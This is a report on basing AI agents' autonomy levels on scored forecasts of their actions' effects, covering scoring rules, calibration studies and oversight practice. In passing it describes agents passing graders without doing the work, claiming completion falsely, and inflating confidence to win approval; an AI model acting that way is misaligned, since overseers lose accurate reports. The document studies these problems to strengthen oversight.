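# Prediction track records as a basis for extending autonomy to AI agents

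## What would it mean for an AI agent to earn autonomy through its predictions?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to complete a task over many steps. It may run code, edit files, send messages or change the settings of other programs. Its overseer is the person or organisation that decides what it may do without approval. Overseers often start by reviewing each action before it happens, and relax this requirement as they come to trust the agent. A prediction track record would give them one basis for doing so. Before acting, the agent would write down what it expects the action to cause. The overseer would then score these predictions against the results and give the agent more freedom if its record was good enough.

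That freedom comes in autonomy levels, each a defined set of actions the agent may take without prior approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the user's role, which is operator at the lowest level, then collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. It treats the level as a design choice separate from ability, since a very capable agent may still have to ask before every step. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, uses one scale for what an agent can do and another for what an organisation allows it to do. The agent's ability determines the most autonomy it could be given, and the organisation weighs risk, reversibility and accountability to decide how much of that to allow. A prediction record would be further evidence for that decision.

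Suppose an agent changes settings on a company's servers, such as memory limits, timeouts and the number of connections a database accepts. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes four levels of autonomy for agents inside companies, which can be used for this agent. At the lowest level, called shadow mode, the agent drafts a change and a person decides and acts. At the second level, the agent makes the change after a person approves it. At the third, it acts alone and a person checks a sample of its changes afterwards. At the fourth, it acts unattended, subject to later audit. The server agent starts at the second level, where a person approves every change.

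An agent can have more autonomy for some kinds of work than for others. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that one global level is less useful than separate permissions for reading, local edits that a person can reverse, outside communication, payments, and changes that are hard to undo. The server agent might be allowed to adjust timeouts without approval but still need it to delete a backup.

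### One turn of the loop

Suppose the company's order-entry application slows down every morning, and the agent traces the delay to a cap of 50 simultaneous database connections. It proposes raising the cap to 80. Before the change is made, the agent enters three forecasts in its prediction log, which records its forecasts and their outcomes. It gives a 90% chance that pages load in under half a second during the next morning peak, a 4% chance that the database runs out of memory within a day, and a 97% chance that no other application using the database shows a higher error rate that day.

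The overseer reads the proposal and its forecasts, then approves or refuses the change. A refusal leaves the forecasts open, since nobody learns what the change would have done. If the overseer approves, the agent makes the change, and monitoring software that the agent cannot edit records what happens over the next day. Suppose pages load quickly and memory does not run out, but the billing application, which shares the database, starts dropping requests. All three forecasts are now settled, meaning that the overseer knows the results and can score them. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. The load-time forecast scores 0.01, and the forecast about other applications scores 0.94.

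Once enough of the agent's forecasts about a class of change have been checked against outcomes, the overseer reviews the agent's level of autonomy for that class. The overseer promotes the agent if its record is good and demotes it if the record is bad, following a rule stated in advance.

Part of this loop already runs in *Kepler* (2026), where an agent plays the puzzle games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark using a simulation it writes itself. Before each move, a tool tries to get a prediction of the next observation from the simulation. If the actual observation differs from the prediction, the tool cancels the rest of the plan and gives the agent the counterexample. This comparison can interrupt a plan, but it doesn't set a standing level of autonomy for the agent.

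Designers also have to choose what the agent should forecast. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has the agent state, at every step, the probability that the whole task will succeed given everything that has happened so far. It uses the final outcome as the label because long tasks have many valid routes, so nobody can cleanly mark a single step as right or wrong. For the server agent, though, one overall number would have hidden the billing fault, because the task was to speed up order entry and it succeeded.

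### Why score predictions as well as results?

An overseer who only tallied results might well have marked the connection change as a success, because a person had approved it and the slow application got faster. Unlike that tally, the missed forecast shows that the agent did not know, or did not take into account, that billing depends on the same database, so its next change to that database deserves a closer look.

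Forecasts also come before the agent acts, so an overseer who knows about billing can read the 97% figure and object in time. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends approval prompts that show the exact effect of an action, because a vague request for confirmation leaves users to verify the action without useful evidence. A forecast that states an effect, its probability and a deadline would be a fairly exact prompt.

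Luck can also affect an agent's track record. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) re-examined the scores of five agent configurations on 108 tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. They checked whether the benchmark's grading logic supported each result, whether traceable computation had produced the passing answer, whether the agent's claim to have finished matched what had happened, and whether the result held on repeated runs. Only 22.6% of 84 recorded passes cleared all four checks. Depending on the model, 18% to 46% of tasks moved between score bands over five runs.

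Scored forecasts would help with that instability. An agent that gives itself a 95% chance of success on tasks where it succeeds half the time will soon have a poor score, even if its first few runs went well. Scored forecasts would help much less with unearned passes, because an agent that has found a way to satisfy the grader without doing the work can correctly predict, with complete confidence, that it will pass.

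Probably the strongest practical argument for considering an agent's predictions is that they can help an overseer decide what to inspect. Suppose two server agents each make 100 changes, of which 90 work. The first agent gives every change a 90% chance of working. The second gives 80 changes a 99% chance, and all of them work. It gives the other 20 a 50% chance, and half of them fail. Both agents have the same success rate, and both are well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities closely match how often the changes work. The second agent also has good discrimination, meaning that its forecasts separate the changes that succeed from those that fail. An overseer with time to inspect 20 changes could check the second agent's 20 doubtful ones and find all ten failures, while checking 20 of the first agent's changes at random would find two on average. For this kind of reason, *Towards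 a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats predictability as a separate dimension of reliability that lets users decide whether to act on an agent's output, verify it or defer.

Prediction scores measure what the agent knows, and a knowledgeable agent can still do damage. If the server agent had forecast a 95% chance that its change would break billing, and then made the change and broke it, that forecast would have scored very well. The forecast protects the company only if the overseer reads it and refuses the change. An overseer would therefore need a count of harmful results as well as the scores.

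Most existing schemes for "earned autonomy" only count how often people accept or correct an agent's work. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, promote an agent skill by skill as people correct its output less often, with a human approving each step. They concede that a low correction rate may come from a reviewer who has stopped checking. IDC (2026), an analyst firm, would reduce human review of an agent that rates vendors' risks once it agrees with people at least 98% of the time and has had no high-severity overrides. A separate literature studies agents' stated confidence, usually to measure or improve reliability. A little theoretical work connects confidence to autonomy. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) and *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) both model the approval of an agent's action as depending on the confidence it reports. In practice, the two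 areas have mostly developed separately, and promoting agents based on scored forecasts would combine them.

### How people extend trust to agents now

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measured how users loosen their control over AI agents. The study draws on two sources. One is use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The other is a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) from customers' software built on Claude. These calls cover far more kinds of work, but the researchers could see each one only in isolation.

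At that time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn the requests off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran it with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users, where a turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift, as users gain experience, from checking actions beforehand to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

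This trust comes from experience, and the evidence for it is mostly in the user's memory. Anthropic points out that approval of every action was the default, so part of the rise may reflect users taking time to change a setting rather than growing trust. Users who reach 750 sessions are also presumably those for whom the tool has worked well.

The stakes were mostly low. Only 0.8% of the sampled tool calls appeared irreversible (an email to a customer, for instance), though that is still about 8,000 calls. About 73% of the sample appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, which is probably an overestimate. Claude itself classified the calls, and some of the riskier ones may have been tests with no real effect. Nearly half of all the calls came from software engineering, where people can test an agent's output before they release it, so the pattern may not hold in fields where checking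 is harder.

In the study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, which is something close to a forecast. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments. Scoring the agent on explicit forecasts could show whether it stops when it should.

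Anthropic has since moved much of the approval of actions from users to an automated classifier. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from 14 August, new sessions on the company's main individual and team plans would run under this classifier, which reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The case for the change is mainly that manual approval had worked badly. Users accepted 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers caught it, compared with 89% for the classifier. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

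Those numbers are a problem for any scheme that treats approvals as evidence of an agent's merit, since a long run of approvals may reflect little more than a tired reviewer. The classifier doesn't provide a track record either, because it evaluates each action separately, so an agent gains no autonomy from a month without problems. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the kind of work the server agent does.

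Microsoft sells the Azure SRE Agent, which closely resembles the server agent and investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. *Run modes*, Microsoft's guidance for customers, advises them to start in a mode where a person approves each infrastructure change, watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and then stop requiring approval for the kinds of action they consistently approve. The guidance includes a sample proposal which forecasts that restarting an application may cause 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. But it bases the agent's autonomy on approvals alone and includes no step for comparing that forecast with the downtime that followed.

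*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic introduced in a post of 22 January 2026 (*Claude's new constitution*), describes the values and behaviour that the company wants from its models. Askell and Carlsmith include this among the company's undertakings to the model: "Aim to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases." They write that trust in anyone's judgment usually depends on insight into their intentions and abilities, through "direct checks or their track record or both", and that people will need tools to work out how far to trust AI judgment for a given type of situation and level of risk. They also want Claude to predict its own behaviour accurately when asked, but they do not connect this to the undertaking on autonomy. They set no threshold for giving Claude more autonomy and do not say what a track record should contain.

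### What the record would have to be like

A prediction log can fill that gap only if its forecasts are honest. Once approval depends on the forecasts, an agent whose training rewards approved changes has a reason to report 97% when it expects 80%. Both theoretical papers start from this conflict. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* adds a less obvious problem, which is that an agent can report its average success rate on every task and be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, while the overseer learns nothing about which tasks will fail. The first of the two imaginary server agents reported its average in this way.

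The log must also be complete, and gaps can arise without bad intent. When the simulation in *Kepler* crashes or makes no prediction, the agent moves anyway, with a warning or a label marking the move as unverified, and a mistaken plan can continue. If the server agent's log omits the changes the agent found hardest to predict, the agent will look more accurate than it is.

A track record needs to cover more changes than one might expect. An agent that breaks something in one change out of twenty still has about a one-in-five chance of making thirty clean changes in a row, so a month without failures may be weak evidence that the agent is reliable.

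The record also has to be relevant to the tasks ahead. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that commits code to a repository, where people can restore the earlier version, with one that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process, where they cannot. Even an excellent record of forecasting the effects of code changes would be weak grounds for letting an agent run the plant.

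## How are an agent's predictions logged and scored?

An overseer can score a forecast only if someone other than the agent can later establish whether it came true. Many natural descriptions of a change are too vague for this. For example, "Raising the connection limit should improve performance, with little risk" gives no size for the improvement, no probability and no deadline, and nobody could tell afterwards whether the risk had materialised. The table compares that description of the server agent's change with one that an overseer could score.

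| Field | Vague entry | Precise entry |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Raise the connection limit | At 22:00 on Monday, raise the order database's cap from 50 connections to 80. To undo, set it back to 50 |
| Not acting | Nothing | With the cap left at 50, a 10% chance of meeting the load-time target below |
| Intended effect | Better performance | A 90% chance that at least 95% of order pages load in under half a second between 8:00 and 10:00 on Tuesday |
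| Side effects | Little risk | A 4% chance that the database runs out of memory; a 97% chance that no other application using it has an error rate more than half a percentage point above its average for the last four Tuesdays |
| Time horizon | None | Tuesday's peak for load times, 24 hours from the change for side effects |
| Settlement | None | The monitoring service runs queries saved with the entry; the on-call engineer rules on missing data |

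The forecast for not acting is easy to leave out, but without it the overseer can't see how much difference the agent expects the change to make. If the agent gave a 90% chance of fast pages with the change and 85% without it, the 90% forecast might score well, but the overseer would still have little reason to approve the change.

Side effects need their own forecasts. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing agents, gives the example of a coding agent that predicts whether a one-line change will fix a bug without introducing new issues. An overseer would do better to ask for one forecast about the fix and another about new issues, because an incorrect forecast of overall success doesn't show whether the change failed to fix the bug or fixed it but broke something else.

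Some predicted effects are quantities, such as the 30 to 60 seconds of downtime forecast in the sample proposal in Microsoft's guidance. An overseer could score that forecast if the agent attached a probability to the range, say 90%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, propose an interval score equal to the width of the range plus, if the result falls outside it, a penalty proportional to the size of the miss. For a 90% range the penalty is 20 times the miss, so 45 seconds of downtime would score 30 and 75 seconds would score 30 + 20 × 15 = 330 (lower is better). A range of 0 to 300 seconds would score 300 in both cases, so a wide range scores badly even when it contains the result. *Predictive Credit* (2026) applies a score of this kind to research agents' forecasts, and also repeats the forecast of one fixed experiment to measure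 how much the answers vary. An overseer could use the same check, because an agent that says 90% and then 70% about the same change has not given a definite probability.

The overseer also needs proof that the forecast came before the result. In *rTaste* (2026), a test of research agents' judgment, the agent registers five experiments and can no longer change them. It then loses its tools and gives a probability and a short reason for each registered event, in a machine-readable format. For *LLM-IDEA* (2026), a system that looks for the mechanisms behind physical data, the researchers committed each prediction and the result that would refute it to a version-controlled repository before the run. They logged later amendments and reported failed predictions as failed. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) adds a hash for each prediction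 file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Those records were local, and a person or agent with control of a repository could replace both the file and its hash. A company should keep the hashes where its agent cannot change them.

An agent may not reliably record predictions just because a prompt tells it to. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built an agent that designs algorithms for finding patterns in DNA. When the prompt only told it to follow the scientific method, the agent skipped the prediction or wrote its hypothesis after the fact. Smith then required it to write a seven-field plan to a file before writing any code, including a predicted numeric range and the result that would prove the hypothesis wrong. In a later controlled test, seven of ten versions of this loop failed to beat independent one-shot attempts by the same model. Logging predictions may not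 make an agent better at its work, so the reason to keep a log has to be what the overseer learns from it.

### Two scores that reward honest probabilities

Suppose an agent believes that an event has probability p and reports q. Its Brier score will be (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so the score it should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The agent gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes, p, because its report q does not affect p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p.

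The logarithmic score is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, again with lower values better. The expected score is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

and its slope as q changes is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the minimum is again at q = p. Gneiting and Raftery call a rule strictly proper when the true belief is the only best report, as it is for both of these.

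Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the score were the plain distance between the forecast and the result, an agent that believed 80% and reported q would expect a score of 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.8 − 0.6q. Lower scores are better, so it would do best to report 100%. Both proofs also assume that the forecast doesn't affect the result, which is unsafe once an overseer acts on forecasts.

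Some researchers reverse the Brier scale, so comparing published figures requires checking which convention each one uses. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, for example, subtracts the Brier score from one so that higher is better.

### Separating calibration from discrimination

A single Brier score mixes the agent's calibration with its discrimination and with the difficulty of its tasks. Murphy separated the three in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a much shorter derivation. Sort the N forecasts into groups by stated probability. Group k has nₖ forecasts with stated probability Pₖ, and the event happens in a fraction fₖ of them. If f is the fraction across all forecasts, then

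Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(Pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f).

Meteorologists call these terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability here means calibration error, so zero is best. Resolution measures how far the groups differ from the average, and more of it lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens.

Suppose three server agents each make 100 changes, of which 90 succeed. Agent A predicts a 0.90 probability of success for every change. Agent B predicts 0.95 for 80 changes, of which 76 succeed, and 0.70 for the other 20, of which 14 succeed. Agent C sorts its changes into the same two groups as B, with the same results, but is overconfident and predicts 0.99 for the first group and 0.90 for the second.

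| Agent | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.0093 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.0893 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B's forecasts help the overseer choose which changes to check, since 6 of B's 10 failures are among the 20 changes it marked as doubtful. Their Brier scores differ by only 0.01, which an overseer could easily dismiss as noise or rounding.

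C's total is close to A's, but its forecasts are nearly as useful as B's, because an overseer who knows C's record can treat its 0.90 as 0.70. Zhu and Ebert explain in a guide to checking weather forecasts that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot add resolution. This suggests giving resolution more weight in promotion decisions, at least when the agent's overconfidence is stable enough to correct.

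The split can make an agent with a short record look better than it is. If every forecast has a different value, each group contains one result and its frequency is 0 or 1. Resolution then equals uncertainty, so the agent appears to separate successes from failures perfectly, and all of its error is attributed to calibration. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that, more generally, the split computed from a sample gives an overly optimistic estimate of the score that recalibration could achieve. Grouping nearby forecasts helps, but Siegert notes that the three terms may then not add up to the original score. A simple precaution is to have the agent choose from a short list of probabilities, with finer steps near 0 and 1, where most forecasts of serious harm will fall.

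### Choosing a baseline

The Brier score's uncertainty term is 0.25 for tasks that succeed half the time and about 0.01 for tasks that succeed 99% of the time. An agent that restarts idle servers and always predicts a 99% chance of success will therefore get a far better Brier score than a skilled forecaster of difficult database migrations. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same situations.

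The usual remedy is a skill score, which for the Brier score is one minus the ratio of the agent's score to that of a baseline forecast. If the baseline forecast is always the 90% average, A's skill score is zero and B's is 1 − 0.08/0.09, or about 11%.

A forecaster's measured skill depends heavily on the baseline. Siegert examined forecasts of European summer temperature over 27 years. The resolution term was 0.079 degrees against the long-run average, but only 0.043 against a baseline that also used the previous summer's temperature. Anyone who knew that summers were getting warmer could have matched much of the apparent skill.

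*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* reports a similar result for agents. After training, an agent's confidence separated steps from successful and failed attempts with scores of 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85 in three simulated environments, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A predictor that used only the number of steps the agent had taken and how much it had written scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the agent in two of the three. Some of the agent's signal remained after the researchers controlled for step count and length, but comparing its confidence only with chance would have greatly overstated its insight.

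For the server agent, a reasonable baseline would be the success rate for the same type of change, on the same type of system, at a similar time of day. The overseer should fix this baseline in advance from earlier data. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Murphy found that, for the Brier skill score, the gain from reporting probabilities that differ from one's actual beliefs becomes negligible as independent forecasts accumulate. Fixing the baseline beforehand avoids the problem, because it then only rescales the agent's score by a constant.

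### Rare disasters

Suppose each change has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wiping the order database, and an agent always reports the chance as zero. By the formula above, this error adds (0 − 0.001)², or one millionth of a point, to its expected Brier score per forecast. Even when the database is lost, the agent scores 1 on that forecast, while one that reported 0.001 scores 0.998.

The Brier score can penalize exaggerating a danger more than ignoring it. *The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2018) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000. A forecast of zero gets a better expected score than a forecast of 1 in 400, although most people would rather have the second forecast. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) shows more generally that a forecast of zero beats any forecast more than twice the true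 probability, if the true probability is below one half.

Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty if the event happens. A forecast of one in a million receives a penalty of 13.8, compared with 6.9 for the honest forecast of one in a thousand. Jewson wants meteorologists to abandon the Brier score for this reason, and *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) also favours the logarithmic score for decisions involving rare, high-impact events. Some critics consider the infinite penalty too heavy. An agent's average could never recover from it, so a practical prediction log would set a minimum permitted forecast.

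The logarithmic score can identify the careless agent only if the disaster happens. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 such changes pass without one, and in that case the agent that reported zero has the better record under both scores. Serafini and colleagues compared a forecast of 0.001 with one a third as large over 10,000 cases. With 2 to 12 events, the confidence interval was too wide to favor either forecast. A probability of 0.001 implies an average of 10 events, which is within that range.

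Asking the agent about more common warning signs, such as failed backups, would give the overseer more predictions to score. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) notes that serious harm often comes from a combination of moderate events, and develops scores for forecasts of such combinations. Suppose a failed backup and a disk fault each have a 10% chance. The chance of both is 1% if they are independent and 10% if they always occur together, so the log should include the joint probability as well as the separate ones.

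### Weighting by severity

It is tempting to multiply the score by a large number whenever a disaster happens. But if w is that multiplier, the expected Brier score becomes wp(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², and the best report is no longer p. It is

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

With a multiplier of 100, an agent that believes the risk is one in a thousand should report about 9%. Calibrated forecasts would then look reckless, and the overseer could no longer read the logged numbers as probabilities.

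*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the same effect when people judge forecasters only after extreme events. In its simulation, one forecast was always 2.5 units higher than the best available forecast. Its average error was about four times as large over all cases (2.51 against 0.64), but smaller among the highest 5% of outcomes (1.16 against 1.35). A company that checked the log only after outages would end up giving more autonomy to agents that overpredict them.

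A milder version appears in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, where one of the training rewards gives successes and failures equal total weight. If 90% of attempts succeed, each failure counts nine times as much as a success, and an agent that believes its chance of success is 90% gets the best expected score by reporting about 50%. This weighting may be harmless in training, where the aim can be to rank attempts, but it would be a poor way to score a log.

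An overseer can avoid the distortion by setting weights before the result is known. For example, every forecast about data loss might count 100 times as much as a forecast about page speed, whether or not data is lost. The agent still gets its best expected score by reporting its honest estimate, but the expected penalty for ignoring a one-in-a-thousand disaster rises to only one ten-thousandth of a point.

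*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes another option, a score built around a decision threshold. Suppose the overseer counts a careful review as a loss of one unit and losing the database as a loss of 1,000. A review that would prevent the larger loss is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.1%. The agent is penalized one unit for each forecast above 0.1%, and 1,000 units for each disaster to which it gave a lower probability. An agent can't expect to gain by misreporting, so the score is proper. It is not strictly proper, because forecasts of 0.2% and 90% receive the same penalty. This may be acceptable if the overseer only has to decide whether to review.

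Statisticians disagree about how much weighted scores add. In several of Lerch and colleagues' simulations, the ordinary logarithmic score distinguished correct forecasts from wrong ones better than proper weighted scores did. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) replies that weighting helps when only some outcomes matter, since a forecast can be good for those outcomes and poor for others. This seems closer to the overseer's position, because someone deciding whether an agent may delete backups has little use for its skill at predicting page speed.

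*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* treats safety as a separate hard constraint and leaves violations out of its overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have a good average. The server agent's overseer could likewise judge the agent's forecasts with a proper scoring rule and set a separate limit on severe incidents, which would apply however good the forecasts were.

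### Forecasts that are hard to settle

A forecast that appears settled may have been scored against the wrong result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses τ-bench, a customer-service test in which earlier reviewers had found errors in 24 of 50 airline tasks. Agents' measured calibration improved noticeably on the 26 sound tasks alone, because an agent that is confident and right but marked wrong looks overconfident. A log therefore needs a way to challenge a result, and it needs to keep both the original ruling and the correction.

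The test can also measure the wrong thing. Smith's agent spent its first 13 days on a synthetic benchmark that tracked real performance poorly, and at one point went 49 consecutive runs without an accepted improvement. Smith replaced the benchmark with real data and moved the scoring code out of the agent's reach. The equivalent for the server agent would be to score its load-time forecasts on customers' actual requests instead of a test script.

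Harm may occur after the forecast's deadline. For example, raising the connection cap might cause no trouble until the billing application runs its month-end job. A 24-hour horizon would miss the fault, while a 30-day horizon would delay every promotion and leave time for other changes to confuse the result. The agent could give separate probabilities of harm within a day, a week and a month. The overseer could count each forecast only when its deadline passes, because counting open forecasts as successes would make the newest changes look safest.

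Other effects do not appear in the data. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) reports a study in which, on average, 6.8% of an agent's actions appeared in no log. A log that can miss actions can also miss their consequences. The forecast that no other application will suffer can be scored only for applications that somebody monitors, and the rest should be labeled "not measured" instead of "no harm found". The overseer could get some idea of how much routine monitoring misses by occasionally inspecting randomly chosen changes thoroughly.

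Nobody can directly observe what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. If the agent raises the cap and pages load quickly, its 10% forecast for leaving the cap alone can't be scored, and the improvement may have come from light traffic that day. Because this change is easy to reverse, the company could raise the cap on randomly chosen mornings and compare them with the others. That would test both forecasts across groups of mornings, but not for any single morning. It wouldn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a backup.

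## How well do AI agents predict the results of their own actions?

Most of the agents that researchers have tested greatly overestimate how often they will succeed. An overseer can correct for this if the overestimate is consistent. But several studies have also found that agents' predictions distinguish poorly between tasks they will complete and tasks they will fail, which this correction can't fix. Nearly all of the evidence is about predicting task completion, and researchers know much less about how well agents predict side effects, which matter more when deciding how much autonomy to give them.

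### Before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that usually span several files. A separate agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work, estimated the chance of success at three stages. Before the attempt, the forecaster could read the code but not run or change it. During the attempt, it saw the work so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch.

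The table gives the average forecast after the task and three AUROC values. AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Actual success | Average forecast afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards | AUROC afterwards, when told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
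| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Before starting a task, Gemini put its chance of success at 99% on average, so its estimates could barely separate harder tasks from easier ones. Asking another model would not have helped much. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the attempt about whether the task would succeed, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

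All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than after seeing the patch. With only 100 tasks, the differences could easily be noise (the 95% interval for GPT's 0.62 runs from 0.50 to 0.75), but a plausible explanation is that a tidy patch reassures the reviewer. On one task involving a browser's dark mode, the agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not know the exact name of an external setting. After seeing the patch, the reviewing agent gave 82%, and the patch failed. The overall result is mildly encouraging for a prediction log, which needs the earlier forecast.

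Forecasts made during a task were less useful. Confidence fell as the task went on in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude put its chance of success at 17% on average, below its actual success rate. An overseer who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped runs that were going to succeed as well as runs that were going to fail.

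Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving a probability reduced overconfidence. Calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency, fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at about twice the cost per review. GPT's forecasts became more pessimistic overall, falling by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones. Applying a standard statistical correction to GPT's ordinary forecasts reduced the error to 0.01. Claude and Gemini lowered their forecasts more on bad patches than on good ones, which suggests that they found real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant.

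If the server agent ran on GPT-5.2-Codex and showed the same pattern, its overseer could correct the average forecast from 73% to about 35%, but the forecasts would still be little help in deciding which changes to inspect.

### Are newer models better?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* compares 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers asked each agent for its confidence after it finished a task. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, a customer-service test, but not on GAIA, which involves web research and handling files. Some of the newest models did worse on GAIA than older ones.

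In the same study, agents attempted every task five times and often failed tasks that they solved on other runs. This limits how accurate any forecast can be, because if the outcome depends on chance events during the run, the best possible forecast beforehand is the task's average success rate.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) had already found that every model tested was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would complete from the ones they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, with Claude models a partial exception. Several frontier models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks, whereas Kaddour and colleagues saw confidence fall. The two results are hard to reconcile, which suggests that an overseer should measure how confidence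 changes for the particular agent and type of work.

Barkan and colleagues also let models see their own earlier failures. Some became less overconfident and made better decisions as a result, while others did not. The company could easily try showing the server agent its own log, but it could not assume that this would help.

Among smaller models, overconfidence seems to decrease as size increases. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing a task in a computer terminal using only the task's description. On two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated by 38 and 41. All the models lowered their forecasts on the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell.

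In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. It forecast a 61.7% chance of success on average, but resolved 10.3% of the problems. Its Brier score was 0.351 (lower is better), whereas a forecaster who gave every problem a 10.3% chance would have scored about 0.092. The model did tend to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to resolve.

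Open research problems are an unusually hard test, and letting the model choose the problems makes it harder, because a model that picks the problems it gives itself a high chance of solving will pick many where that estimate is too high. But an agent that proposes its own work makes a similar selection. The server agent proposes the changes it predicts will succeed, so its forecasts for them may be more inflated than its forecasts for changes chosen by someone else.

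Newer agents' predictions can also be too cautious. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra could predict how long they would take to finish a task. The agents mostly overestimated, while people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take. No published study seems to have tested whether Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra gives calibrated probabilities of success on agent tasks.

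### Predicting a score instead of success

Many of the server agent's forecasts would concern quantities, such as load times. Smith tested such forecasts with the DNA agent, which ran on the model GLM-4.7. Five of the experimental set-ups kept the step in which the agent predicts a range for its score. The score fell inside that range 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the set-up. In four of the five, most of the scores outside the range were below it.

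The agent did not become more accurate over a run, even when it could read its past predictions and results. Accuracy was lowest, at 32%, when the agent no longer had to compare its last prediction with the result, so making that comparison may have helped. Smith concludes that better forecasts will take more than giving an agent information about the problem and its past predictions, then asking it to predict.

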